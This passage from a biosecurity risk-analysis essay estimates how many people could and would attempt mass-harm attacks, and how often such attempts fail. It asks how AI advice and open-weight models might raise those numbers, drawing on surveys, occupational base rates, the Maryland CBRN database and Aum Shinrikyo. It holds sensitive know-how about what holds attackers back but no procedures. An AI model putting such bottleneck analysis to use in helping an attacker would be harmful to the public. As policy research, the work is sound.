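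None of this shows how much AI would help someone who already has some laboratory training. There are fewer such people than novices, but they have less to learn. METR's author expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. If an attack requires a lot of it, advice from an AI model will not make a novice capable, and N will stay close to the number of trained people.

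Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. Beginners pick up basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. Jia and colleagues think the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, which high-school students and amateurs regularly learn. Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments that count on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. Harvard's Belfer Center goes further, saying that AI can replace knowledge that once took decades of experience to gain.

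In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses the history of weapons programs to argue the opposite. The Soviet Union designed an anthrax weapon at a Russian institute and sent samples and detailed procedures to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only after the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the procedure to the site required three additional years of experiments. She argues that some knowledge is spread across a team, with no individual having all of it, and is lost when the team breaks up. She also argues that an untrained person cannot tell when an AI model's advice is wrong. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, likewise argues that people learn laboratory skills from mentors at the bench.

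Part of the disagreement is about which attacks to count. The Soviet factories had to produce an agent in bulk and turn it into a weapon, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley criticizes other assessments for considering only production. Esvelt was concerned with a contagious virus, which multiplies on its own once it is spreading. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence strongly supports a small N for attacks that require industrial-scale production, but gives weaker support for attacks that don't.

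The Active Site results support both sides of the argument. More than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells, which the organizers had expected to be hard because it seemed to depend on hands-on teaching. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, so video may convey some of the skill that text does not. But far more people failed the later tasks than anybody had predicted, and 17 of the 29 people who had a workable plan for the DNA task still failed it. After a roundtable of more than 50 experts, the Federation of American Scientists cautioned policymakers in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) against assuming either that impressive AI output means real-world ability or that today's bottlenecks will last.

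Automation may reduce the need for skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. People still built it, prepared its supplies and dealt with some breakdowns, and the work does not establish that novices could do anything dangerous with it. But if many people could hire such a laboratory, an N estimated for people working by hand would be too low.

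### How soon open models catch up

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), measures how far the best models that anybody can download trail the best closed ones. As of December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a publicly available closed model had first reached its score on a general index of ability 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Several other flagship open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind at launch.

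Other measurements are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap of about four months, and Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer one for cybersecurity. These figures cover general ability or hacking, and the lag in biology could differ.

If a developer keeps a dangerous capability to itself or offers it only to vetted customers, N stays low for roughly the length of the lag. It stays low somewhat longer if companies reach a given score privately before they release anything, which Raschka thinks is possible. If a closed model is on general sale, people already have the tool, and the developer's safeguards count as part of r, the reliability of defenses. Those safeguards stop counting once an equivalent open-weight model is released.

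Laboratory trials are slow by comparison. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after their trial ended. By then, open-weight models had probably caught up with the models they tested, at least in general ability. The METR proposal is to run a new trial about every six months, but it covers only releases that a company can reverse, which excludes open weights.

Open models will not raise N much if something other than advice, such as a lack of hands-on skill or materials, stops most people. If they mainly lack advice, N could rise very fast. Suppose 5,000 people could carry out an attack and a new closed model would raise that number to 500,000. In the worked example, the required reliability would rise from zero to 99 percent, and the developer's own safeguards might count toward it for only a few months.

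### Mistakes that distort the count

Fewer people can carry out a published procedure than can read it. All 153 people in the Active Site trial could search the scientific literature, but nine finished the core tasks. The staff at Stepnogorsk had the full procedures, samples and a factory, but could not produce the weapon unaided.

Degrees and publications are poor proxies for skill. Sotos's 180,000 authors are 36 times as many as Esvelt's 5,000 doctorates, but an author may never have worked in a laboratory. Counting only doctorates leaves out the technicians and students who Esvelt thought might be just as numerous. Jia and colleagues mention that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. That is reasonable evidence that many people can learn basic laboratory work, but it doesn't show how many could carry out an attack.

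Treating N as fixed is the most serious mistake over a long period, since a discovery or a new model can change it suddenly. Suppose N is 5,000 today, and in each of the next ten years it has a 10 percent chance of jumping to 500,000 and staying there. The expected average over the decade is then about 210,000. With the other inputs from the worked example, defenses would have to stop 97.6 percent of otherwise successful attempts. A planner who assumed N would stay at 5,000 would conclude no defenses were necessary.

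## Estimating how many capable people would want to attack

The rate of intent, q, covers only people who start a serious attempt in a given year. Pollsters can more easily measure how many people say they like the idea of mass death or would be willing to use violence themselves. Both shares are far larger than q, because almost no one with a violent wish acts on it. An analyst who used either share as q in the formula for required reliability would predict thousands of attacks that never happen.

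### What people tell pollsters

Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, in *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, asked 12,250 people in four countries whether they agreed with seven statements, including that society should be burned to the ground and that they fantasized about a natural disaster that would wipe out most of humanity and let a small group start again. The share of respondents who strongly agreed with all seven was 3 percent in the United Kingdom, 5 percent in the United States, 8 percent in Australia and 10 percent in Canada.

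Five percent of American adults is about 13 million people, but clearly not all of them would attack. Someone who daydreams about a natural disaster has not said they would cause one. Fitz, Stecula and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mindset to gain?* that nobody knows whether people who express willingness in such surveys would act on it.

Questions about a person's own willingness to kill come closer to measuring q, but still not very close. In the 2023 round of an annual American survey, 1.8 percent of respondents were very or completely willing to kill someone to advance an important political objective, according to *Single-year change in views of democracy and society*. That would be about 4.7 million adults. Americans commit at most a few dozen political killings in a typical year. Even if there were 50, only about one in 94,000 of the people who said they were willing would have killed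 anyone that year. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* (Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) found few changes in willingness in the 2025 round.

The question also asked people to imagine a situation in which they thought violence was justified, and most of them will never believe they are in one. Wording affects answers a good deal even for milder questions. Defusing American Anger's *Many people hugely overstate Americans' support for political violence* quotes a 2022 paper by the polarization researcher Sean Westwood and colleagues, whose median estimate of support for partisan violence was 2.9 percent, compared with 18.5 percent in earlier research.

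### Why surveys cannot find one person in a million

Some people answer surveys carelessly, as a joke, or only to collect a reward. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) put trap questions to 11,114 American adults who had volunteered for online polls. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8 percent said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, though the United States built only two. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that in an earlier experiment, 12 percent of volunteers under 30 claimed to have a license to operate a nuclear submarine.

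False answers like these hardly matter when the true share is 40 percent, but they far outnumber the true ones when it is one in a million. Suppose pollsters questioned all 10 million people capable of some attack, ten of whom intended to attack that year, and all ten admitted it, which is unlikely. If one person in a thousand said yes as a joke, there would be 10,000 false confessions and ten true ones, and the estimate of q would be about a thousand times too high. Even if the pollsters could remove 99 percent of the jokers without removing any real attackers, the estimate would still be eleven times too high.

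Real screening does much worse than that. Mercer found that 7 percent of people said yes to at least ten of fifteen yes-or-no questions, and that trap questions cut this share to 1 percent. Matching respondents to voter records made the problem worse, because it mostly removed honest people who had not wanted to give their names.

Pollsters who recruit people at random, usually by mail, get far fewer bogus answers. In the volunteer poll that Pew Research Center checked, 20 percent of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3 percent in a randomly recruited sample. Some error remains even with random recruitment. In one comparison, 1 to 2 percent of randomly recruited respondents gave the run of yes answers that almost nobody could give truthfully. Even a 1 percent error is ten thousand times as large as a rate of one in a million.

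An ordinary survey is also too small to reliably include such rare people. Asia Times (2025) describes a poll of 1,600 Americans that repeated the question about wiping out most of humanity. If one person in a million intended to do this, the chance that the sample included at least one of them would be 0.16 percent.

### People who already hold lethal power

Behavior is a better guide. In some occupations, ordinary employees could kill many people on any working day, and the cases in which one did are hard to miss. Dividing the number of cases by the person-years worked in the occupation gives a yearly rate. The workforce sizes below are rough guesses, so the rates are accurate to within a factor of two or three at best.

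**Airline pilots** are the most useful group for this estimate, because a pilot can kill hundreds of people within minutes and with no further preparation. Official investigators concluded that pilots deliberately crashed a Royal Air Maroc flight in 1994 (44 deaths), a LAM Mozambique flight in 2013 (33 deaths) and a Germanwings flight in 2015 (150 deaths). American investigators also blamed pilots for the crashes of a SilkAir flight in 1997 and an EgyptAir flight in 1999, but Indonesian investigators reached no conclusion about the SilkAir crash, and Egypt disputed the American finding on the EgyptAir crash.

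If airlines employed about 200,000 pilots on average from 1994 through 2023, that is 6 million person-years, and five crashes make a rate of 0.8 per million pilots per year. Counting only the three undisputed cases lowers the rate to 0.5. Adding the losses of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 and China Eastern Flight 5735, in which someone in the cockpit is suspected, raises it to 1.2. All these figures leave out failed attempts. In October 2023, for example, an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit of a Horizon Air flight tried to shut off its engines, and the crew stopped him.

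**Health workers** can kill for years before anybody notices. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998, according to the official inquiry. If Britain had about 30,000 family doctors on average over fifty years, he is one known killer of this kind in 1.5 million person-years, or 0.7 per million person-years. The case shows that a skilled, settled professional may want to kill many people, and that a count of known offenders may be too low. But Shipman killed his victims one at a time, so he is a poor model for someone planning a single large attack.

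Biodefense staff come closest to the people this estimate is about. In 2001, anthrax spores mailed to American journalists and politicians killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at an Army laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and in 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. Amodei writes that Ivins "seems to have orchestrated" the attacks. If about 10,000 people in the United States worked with dangerous pathogens each year for fifty years, one attacker in those 500,000 person-years is a rate of 2 per million person-years.

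A rate based on a single case is very uncertain. For one observed event, the usual 95 percent range is 0.025 to 5.6 expected events, so the biodefense rate could be anywhere from 0.05 to 11 per million. Choosing the group after seeing the case also makes the rate too high, because nobody would have computed a rate for biodefense staff if Ivins had been a pharmacist. If ten occupations of the same size had comparable power and only one had produced an attacker, the rate across all of them would be 0.2 per million.

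The pilot and anthrax cases may overstate how many capable people would spend months preparing a mass killing. A suicidal pilot needs only a few minutes of resolve, and most such pilots were probably more concerned with their own deaths than with killing passengers. The anthrax letters told recipients to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible. But the cases may also understate the number, because airlines and Army laboratories screen their staff, and nobody screens the people who might gain a capability from AI.

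### Mass shooters and suicide attackers

The people in the next two groups have already shown intent, so an analyst has to choose a population to divide their number by. The FBI counted 48 active-shooter incidents in the United States in 2023, in which somebody was killing or trying to kill people in a populated place. Most American adults could obtain a gun, so dividing by all 260 million adults is reasonable and gives about 0.2 incidents per million adults a year.

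Suicide attackers have struck several thousand times since the early 1980s. If there were 5,000 attacks over forty years, among an average of four billion adults, the rate was about 0.03 per million adults per year. Most of the attacks came in a few wars and insurgencies, where organizations recruited and equipped the attackers, so the rate was far higher among young men in those places and close to zero in most countries.

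| Group | Attacks | Person-years (rough) | Yearly rate per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots | 5 | 6 million | 0.8 |
| British family doctors | 1 | 1.5 million | 0.7 |
| American biodefense staff | 1 | 500,000 | 2 |
| American adults, active shootings | 48 | 260 million | 0.2 |
| Adults worldwide, suicide attacks | about 5,000 | 160 billion | 0.03 |

Bostrom's guess, converted to a yearly rate, is about 0.02 per million, just below the bottom row. In the worked example with a million capable actors, a q of 0.2 per million requires defenses that stop 97.5 percent of otherwise successful attempts, and a q of 2 per million requires 99.75 percent. Moving from the middle to the top of the table therefore cuts the share of these attempts that defenses can let through by a factor of ten, from 2.5 percent to 0.25 percent.

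The number of deaths in an attack is a poor measure of how many people the attacker wanted to kill. In the Columbine High School shooting of 1999, two students killed 13 people, but they had also planted propane bombs that did not go off. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) notes that the bombs could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. An analyst who counted only attacks with at least a hundred deaths would leave Columbine out of q, even though the bombs' failure should be counted in s, the unopposed success rate.

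### What the absence of a contagious attack adds

In the past twenty years, no one is known to have released a contagious agent to start an epidemic. If Sotos's 180,000 authors could all have done so, the upper bound calculated earlier puts q below about 0.8 per million a year. This happens to be the pilots' rate, so the record is only just compatible with biologists being as likely to attack as pilots.

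If biologists and pilots had the same underlying rate, an analyst could pool the two records. Adding the biologists' 3.6 million person-years to the pilots' 6 million gives five events in 9.6 million, or about 0.5 per million person-years.

If 5,000 people can make a known virus, as Esvelt counted, twenty years without an attack amount to only 100,000 person-years. The upper bound on the attack rate rises to 30 per million person-years, and if these people attacked at the pilots' rate, there would be a 92 percent chance of no attacks in twenty years. Pooling this record with the pilots' barely changes the estimate. Esvelt counted no one in 2021 who could cause a pandemic, so the absence of such attacks is no evidence about motive.

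Amodei writes that Ivins, the mail bomber Theodore Kaczynski and Aum Shinrikyo did not use contagious agents because even these skilled attackers could not make or obtain them. If he is right, the fact that they did not use these agents is not evidence that similar people would avoid them in future.

### Who would press the button

The philosopher Émile Torres has tried to identify the people who would cause a catastrophe if they could. Torres imagines that everyone on Earth has access to a button that would destroy the world, and asks who would press it on purpose. To want human extinction, a person must be suicidal, because they would die too, and omnicidal, meaning they want everyone else to die.

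This rules out most of the people whom governments call terrorists. Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?* that the Irish Republican Army wanted Northern Ireland, a goal that human extinction would have defeated. Most states also want to survive. According to Torres, some apocalyptic groups have hoped to bring about the deaths of most other people, and other groups have sought their own deaths, such as Heaven's Gate, 39 of whose members killed themselves in 1997. No notable group has had both aims.

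Individuals are harder to rule out. Torres thinks that lone people with private grievances are probably the most common type, and argues that the Columbine killers would plausibly have pressed the button. James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010 and wanted humans to stop having children, might have pressed one that sterilized everybody. These are guesses about particular people, and they don't show how common such people are.

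Groups are also hard to classify. Torres's August 2016 journal article lists the Islamic State among movements that had advocated something like omnicide, but the magazine article four months later uses it as an example of a group whose goals depend on people surviving. Groups can hold apocalyptic beliefs and still expect to rule afterward, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

The button test is of little use as a survey. For example, *thought experiment given a button to terminate all humanity* (2024) put a version of the question to users of the LessWrong forum, and two voted to end all life while three voted against. That result is not good evidence that 40 percent of people are omnicidal.

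Wanting human extinction is a much stricter condition than this estimate needs. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, separates it from three other goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, and setting off worldwide violence or an apocalyptic war. Someone with any of these goals might start a mass-harm attack, as might someone who only wanted to kill the people of one city. Each kind of attack needs its own q.

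Kaczynski, who wanted to end industrial society but did not aim to kill everyone, is the usual example of a person who would have used a more powerful weapon. Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that a man of Kaczynski's ability, willing to give up a mathematics professorship for a cabin in the woods, could have learned the necessary biology if he had known that it could threaten civilization. If so, an estimate of the future rate based on past behavior would be too low, because some people have goals that no weapon within their reach could serve. The link between opinion and action is weak, however. Esvelt said in the same interview that many people have said nature would be better off without humanity, and that he was a fairly radical environmentalist himself as a teenager.

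### Whether skilled people are less likely to attack

Amodei's argument about the disciplined biologist and the disturbed loner implies that q is unusually low among people who are capable today. He writes that ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated". If so, giving the loner the biologist's ability raises both the number of capable people and the average rate at which they attack.

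The difficulty is that many terrorists are well educated, as Amodei acknowledges in a footnote. The economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková reported in 2003 that Hezbollah fighters who died in action were somewhat better educated than other Lebanese of similar age. Torres cites research describing the largest group within the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement, as well-educated and technically literate men.

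Amodei replies that the two observations are compatible. If an attack takes great skill, everyone who succeeds will be skilled, however rare malice is among skilled people. Suppose 1 million people in a country of 100 million have the skill, and that one in a million skilled people and ten in a million unskilled people have the motive. Only one person has both. Anyone who studied successful attackers would find that all of them were skilled, and might conclude that education makes people more likely to become terrorists. But 990 unskilled people also have the motive, so if AI gave everyone the skill, the number of potential attackers would rise from 1 to 991.

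This argument is sound for difficult attacks, but it explains less about ordinary fighters, whose work does not take much schooling. The more likely explanation for them is that armed groups choose their most able volunteers. Such selection would also hide a negative correlation, but it means that an organization can find skilled people with the motive even when they are rare, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

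Surveys don't clearly show whether educated people are more or less likely to want destruction. Arceneaux and colleagues conclude that less educated people are generally more drawn to chaos, with Australia as an exception. Yet in all four countries studied, their model predicts that millennial men with a degree are more likely than those without one to be in the most destructive group. In the United States, it predicts 4 percent of those with a degree and 1 percent of those without. Joke answers could produce this result. Mercer found that people who claimed to be college graduates failed trap questions 11 percentage points more often than people who claimed only some college education.

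Amodei's strongest objection to his own argument is that disturbed people may not want to use the means even when they have them, which would instead keep q low among newcomers. If every American adult were capable of a biological attack, there would be about one attempt a year if one in fifty active shooters would choose it over a gun, and about one a century if one in five thousand would. No one has measured the fraction who would choose a biological attack, and we can't infer it from past shooters' choices because they did not have that option. The number of completed attempts would be lower still, because some people would begin and then give up.

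### How q changes as more people become capable

When the capable population grows, q becomes the average of its values for the old and new groups, weighted by their sizes. Suppose 5,000 experts can carry out an attack today and AI enables 500,000 novices to do the same. The number of capable people rises 101-fold, and the number of attempts would too if the two groups were equally malicious.

| Assumption | Experts' rate per million | Novices' rate per million | Attempts a year before | Attempts a year after | Increase |
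|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate | 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.505 | 101 times |
| Experts less malicious | 0.2 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.501 | 501 times |
| Experts more malicious | 2 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 11 times |

The second row follows Amodei's argument. The third uses the rates for biodefense staff and active shooters, and is no less defensible on the evidence above. Once the capability spreads, the first two rows give almost the same number of attempts, because nearly everyone who is capable is a novice. The experts' rate therefore helps explain why attacks have been rare, but has very little effect on predictions of a future in which novices can attack. Those predictions need a rate for the general population, so active shootings may be a better starting point than the Ivins case. Righetti's report for GovAI uses radicalization rates instead.

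The novices who gain the ability will not be a random sample, either. Most people have no reason to spend six months learning to carry out an attack, so a high proportion of those who do will intend to carry one out. Kaczynski and Aum Shinrikyo, for example, worked to acquire their abilities because they already wanted to attack.

N and q must therefore describe the same group of people. Suppose 10 million novices could carry out an attack after six months of help from an AI model, 1,000 of them complete the six months, and ten of those attack in a given year. An analyst can set N to 10 million and q to one in a million, or N to 1,000 and q to one in a hundred. Both give ten attempts a year. Multiplying the larger N by the larger q gives 100,000 attempts a year, and multiplying the smaller N by the smaller q gives one attempt in a thousand years.

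## How many attackers give up or fail on their own

Most people who start planning a mass-harm attack never carry one out. Some settle for an easier weapon or lose patience. Others can't get the materials, make something that doesn't work, or fail to deliver it to the target. These losses are called attrition, and they happen even when no police officer or safeguard stops the attacker.

When attackers give up or fail on their own, they lower s, the unopposed success rate in the formula for required reliability. In the worked example, one attempt in five would succeed, so defenses have to stop 99.5 percent. If only one in fifty would succeed, they have to stop 95 percent. Below about one in a thousand, the risk would stay under the limit without any defenses.

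### The Maryland database

The University of Maryland keeps a public database of plots by non-state actors to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It includes 581 attempts to obtain such a weapon, according to Righetti's GovAI report, and 263 of them (45 percent) succeeded. Individuals succeeded in 21 of 82 attempts, including 10 of 48 attempts to obtain biological agents.

Righetti's 263 successes are probably the plots that got as far as an attack or an attempted one, rather than every plot that obtained a weapon. In the rest, the plotters gave up or failed, or the police stopped them. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), the university's own account of the database, counts 593 events from 1990 to 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. At least 284 plots must therefore have obtained a weapon, which is 21 more than Righetti's successes, although the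 newer count has only 12 more events. For biological agents, Binder has 28 attacks or attempts in about 132 events, almost the same as Righetti's 26 successes in 130.

For the twentieth century, Righetti cites a 2001 survey by Seth Carus, a historian of biological weapons. Carus found 14 cases of terrorists interested in a biological weapon, and eight of them acquired one. In a later review, *The History of Biological Weapons Use* (Carus, 2015), he cautioned that some supposed uses never took place or rest on poor evidence.

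| Record | Count | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plots that reached an attack or attempt | 284 of 593 | 48% | Binder |
| Plots by individuals that succeeded | 21 of 82 | 26% | GovAI |
| Individuals seeking biological agents who succeeded | 10 of 48 | 21% | GovAI |
| Terrorists interested in a biological weapon who acquired one | 8 of 14 | 57% | GovAI, from Carus |
| Attacks or attempts that caused known deaths | 65 of 284 | 23% | Binder |
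| Terrorist attacks of any kind in Europe that killed anybody | about 5,500 of 21,500 | 26% | GovAI |
| The same in the United States | about 300 of 3,000 | 10% | GovAI |

The percentages from the smaller samples are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 12 to 34 percent for the 10 in 48, and 33 to 79 percent for Carus's 8 in 14. Binder's report gives the share of attacks with known deaths as 31.3 percent, but 65 of 284 is 23 percent. In another 28 attacks, public sources don't show how many people the weapon killed.

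The 10 in 48 can't be used directly as s in the formula, because police stopped some of the 38 failed plots, and those count toward r, the reliability of defenses. If police stopped half of the 38, and those plots would otherwise have reached an attack at the same rate as the rest, then s would be 10 in 29, or 34 percent.

Plots that reach the attack stage also tend to fall far short of mass harm. The 284 attacks and attempts killed 546 people that Binder could count, so no single attack in his data killed a thousand. Since none of the 593 recorded plots did so, the rule of three gives a chance of at most about 0.5 percent per plot. But few of those plots aimed to kill thousands, so this is not a useful upper bound on s.

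### What the records leave out

The database uses only public sources, so it omits plotters who lost interest after a month and told nobody. If there were four unnoticed failures for every recorded failure by an individual seeking a biological agent, the success rate would be 10 in 200, or 5 percent, instead of 21 percent.

This error cancels out if the number of attempts comes from the same database, because 48 attempts at 21 percent and 200 attempts at 5 percent both give ten attacks. But if an analyst takes s from the database and q from a source that includes people who fail quietly, such as a radicalization rate, the estimate of successful attacks in this example would be about four times too high.

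Binder's figures suggest that events are recorded unevenly across ideologies. All 22 events by anti-abortion extremists were attacks, but only 2 of the 22 by right-wing extremists were. Some anti-abortion extremists presumably gave up on plots, but clinics probably reported attacks while nobody reported abandoned plans. The police, by contrast, probably found many right-wing plots early.

Successful attacks can go unrecorded too. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh gave 751 people in Oregon food poisoning, and health officials blamed restaurant workers until members of the group confessed a year later.

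Past attackers also mostly sought to do less harm than the attacks in this estimate would, which biases the record in two directions. About half of the biological events involved toxins, which are poisons that do not spread from person to person, and Binder lists no biological attack since 2011 that used anything else. Poisoning a few people is easier than starting an epidemic, so the 21 percent is probably too high for an epidemic. But death tolls are low partly because many terrorists attack property or want publicity, so not every attack without deaths was a failed attempt to kill.

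### Switching to something easier

Binder lists 32 plots that the plotters abandoned, and in 12 of them they went on to plan a conventional attack. A British couple planning to use ricin in 2016 switched to a bomb. In Sydney in 2017, an Islamic State cell dropped a chemical plot and tried to put a bomb on an airliner. When that failed, it went back to chemicals, and police stopped the cell.

Binder thinks many successful conventional attackers may also have considered an unconventional weapon first without leaving a trace in the database. In the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller quotes a memo from an al-Qaeda laptop seized in 2004 that advised members to "make use of that which is available" rather than waste time on what was out of reach.

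A plotter who switches to a gun or a bomb no longer adds to the risk of an epidemic but may still kill people. Binder raises the possibility that a government might prefer not to make plotters abandon a chemical or biological plot that would probably fail, because they might switch to a method that works.

The database has little information about how long plotters keep trying, although a biological project may take many months. If one plotter in ten gave up each month, only 28 percent would still be working after a year. Righetti's report includes forecasts of how long people would persist, which are best considered with its full estimate.

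### Aum Shinrikyo

Few non-state groups have had as much money or scientific talent as Aum Shinrikyo. *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (Allison, 2009) says it had $1 billion in the bank. Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. Mueller cites $30 million for its sarin program alone, compared with the $2,000 to $4,000 that al-Qaeda apparently set aside for all its research on weapons of mass destruction.

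The cult's biological program failed repeatedly in the early 1990s. Members released what they believed were botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Scientists later found that the anthrax was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. But the cult's chemical program produced sarin that killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. The following March, members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. A fourteenth victim died in 2020.

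Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study of how the cult developed its weapons. His team interviewed key members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. In Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explained the difference between the cult's chemical and biological programs by saying that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, was trained in virology rather than in growing bacteria, which are the source of both anthrax and botulinum toxin.

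So money and degrees did not make up for lacking a particular practical skill. If the FBI is right about Bruce Ivins, one man who worked with anthrax every day succeeded where a wealthy cult had failed. This is good evidence that s is low among people without the relevant practice, even if they are rich.

The failures are weaker evidence of how often other groups would fail. Suppose a group fails in all ten of its attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the chance of success per attempt would be 26 percent. But if all ten failed because nobody in the group knew how to do one essential thing, they count as only one trial, and the upper bound is 95 percent. The group might succeed on its next attempt if it hired the right person.

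Aum also shows why an attacker who fails with one weapon should stay in the count. The cult kept going for years and killed people with the weapon it could make, though an analyst who looked only at its biological program in 1993 would have estimated s as close to zero.

### Twenty steps to a bomb

Mueller argues that attrition makes it almost impossible for a terrorist group to build and set off a nuclear bomb. The group would have to steal or buy enough uranium, get it out of the country, recruit skilled and loyal people, build a device in secret, smuggle it to the target and detonate it. A failure at any step could end the project. Allison reports that Mueller listed 20 steps and put the chance of success at less than one in a million.

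A group with a 50 percent chance of success at each of 20 independent steps has about a one in a million chance of completing them all. If its chance at each step is one in three, its chance of completing them all falls to one in 3.5 billion, close to the one in three billion that *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) attributes to Mueller. If its chance at each step is 90 percent, its chance of completing them all is 12 percent. Nobody has measured the actual chances at each step.

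The result also depends on how many steps an analyst divides the work into. Ten steps with a 50% chance of success each give an overall chance of 1 in 1,024. If the analyst splits each step in two and keeps the odds at 50%, the overall chance drops to about one in a million, though the job is no harder.

Allison makes a similar objection to the list itself. He points out that a group would have to complete some of the steps before it could try to get uranium, so those steps can't lower the chance that an attempt succeeds once it has reached that point. He considers others unnecessary, such as having a technically skilled team waiting in the target country. If five of the 20 steps were already done and another five weren't needed, a 50% chance at each of the remaining ten would give an overall chance of one in 1,024.

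Some steps also allow more than one try. A group that could try each step three times, with an even chance each time, would pass a given step 87.5 percent of the time and all 20 about 7 percent of the time. This overestimates the group's chances, because someone who fails for lack of skill will probably fail again, as Aum did, and the police may end the project after one mistake.

The most important reply is that the steps are not independent. Someone who passes the first step is probably more able than average, and so has a better chance at the next. Righetti gives the example of a surgeon who has succeeded at ten operations and so probably has a better chance than the average surgeon of succeeding at the eleventh. For the same reason, he raises his estimate of how many of the people who succeed in the laboratory could also manage the practical side of an attack.

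An invented example shows how much differences in ability can matter. Suppose one would-be attacker in a hundred is very able and passes each step 95 percent of the time, while the others pass each step 49.5 percent of the time. About half of all the attackers pass the first step, as in Mueller's calculation. But after ten steps, about seven in eight of those still going are very able. About one in 279 of those who started finishes all twenty steps, compared with one in a million in his calculation.

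Downes and Hobbs add that the method comes from engineering, and that terrorists, unlike reactor parts, change their behavior to defeat the analyst. When airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorist groups took more hostages and attempted more assassinations, and about as many civilians died as before. Downes and Hobbs conclude that any numerical estimate of the risk of nuclear terrorism is misleading, and that models are more useful for finding out where experts disagree.

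The historical record can't settle the argument. About 18 of Binder's events involved attempts to get nuclear material, and none led to an explosion, but with so few attempts, the chance of success could be as high as about 15 percent. Still, the long period without a mass-casualty attack using an unconventional weapon counts against the most alarming forecasts. After the Tokyo attack, some senior American figures predicted such an attack within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), which looked back after about 25 years.

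In 2004 Allison estimated that, if governments did no more than they were doing, the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on a great city within a decade was more than 50 percent. At exactly 50 percent per decade, the chance of no attack from 2004 to 2026 would be about 22 percent. The absence of an attack is also weaker evidence against his estimate because governments did do more, including spending billions of dollars on nuclear security.

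### Which losses AI could reduce

AI is most likely to reduce failures caused by not knowing what to do. Binder finds that people who pursue these weapons generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, so AI has a lot of room to help them. In the laboratory trial described earlier, better advice might have roughly doubled the number of successes on the DNA task.

AI could also reduce discouragement by answering questions at any hour and shortening the work. In the example where one plotter in ten gives up each month, cutting the project from twelve months to four would raise the share who last to the end from 28 to 66 percent, even if plotters were no more determined. Some plotters who would have switched to a bomb might also stay with the harder weapon if it no longer looked hopeless.

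Other attackers give up or fail for reasons that have less to do with information. Advice doesn't supply materials or hands-on skill, and it can't make a nervous accomplice reliable. Plotters may still prefer a gun because it is familiar. Delivery can fail for reasons that no written plan anticipates, although an AI model might help someone prepare for the more common ones. Righetti treats help with laboratory work and with planning an operation as separate capabilities, because AI could improve one much more than the other.

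The stages of an attack that AI doesn't make easier limit how much it can raise the success rate. Suppose an attack has four independent stages and attackers have a 30 percent chance of passing each, so about 0.8 percent succeed. If AI doubled the chance at three of the stages, about 6.5 percent would succeed, eight times as many. But even if AI made success at those three stages certain, 70 percent of attackers would still fail at the fourth.

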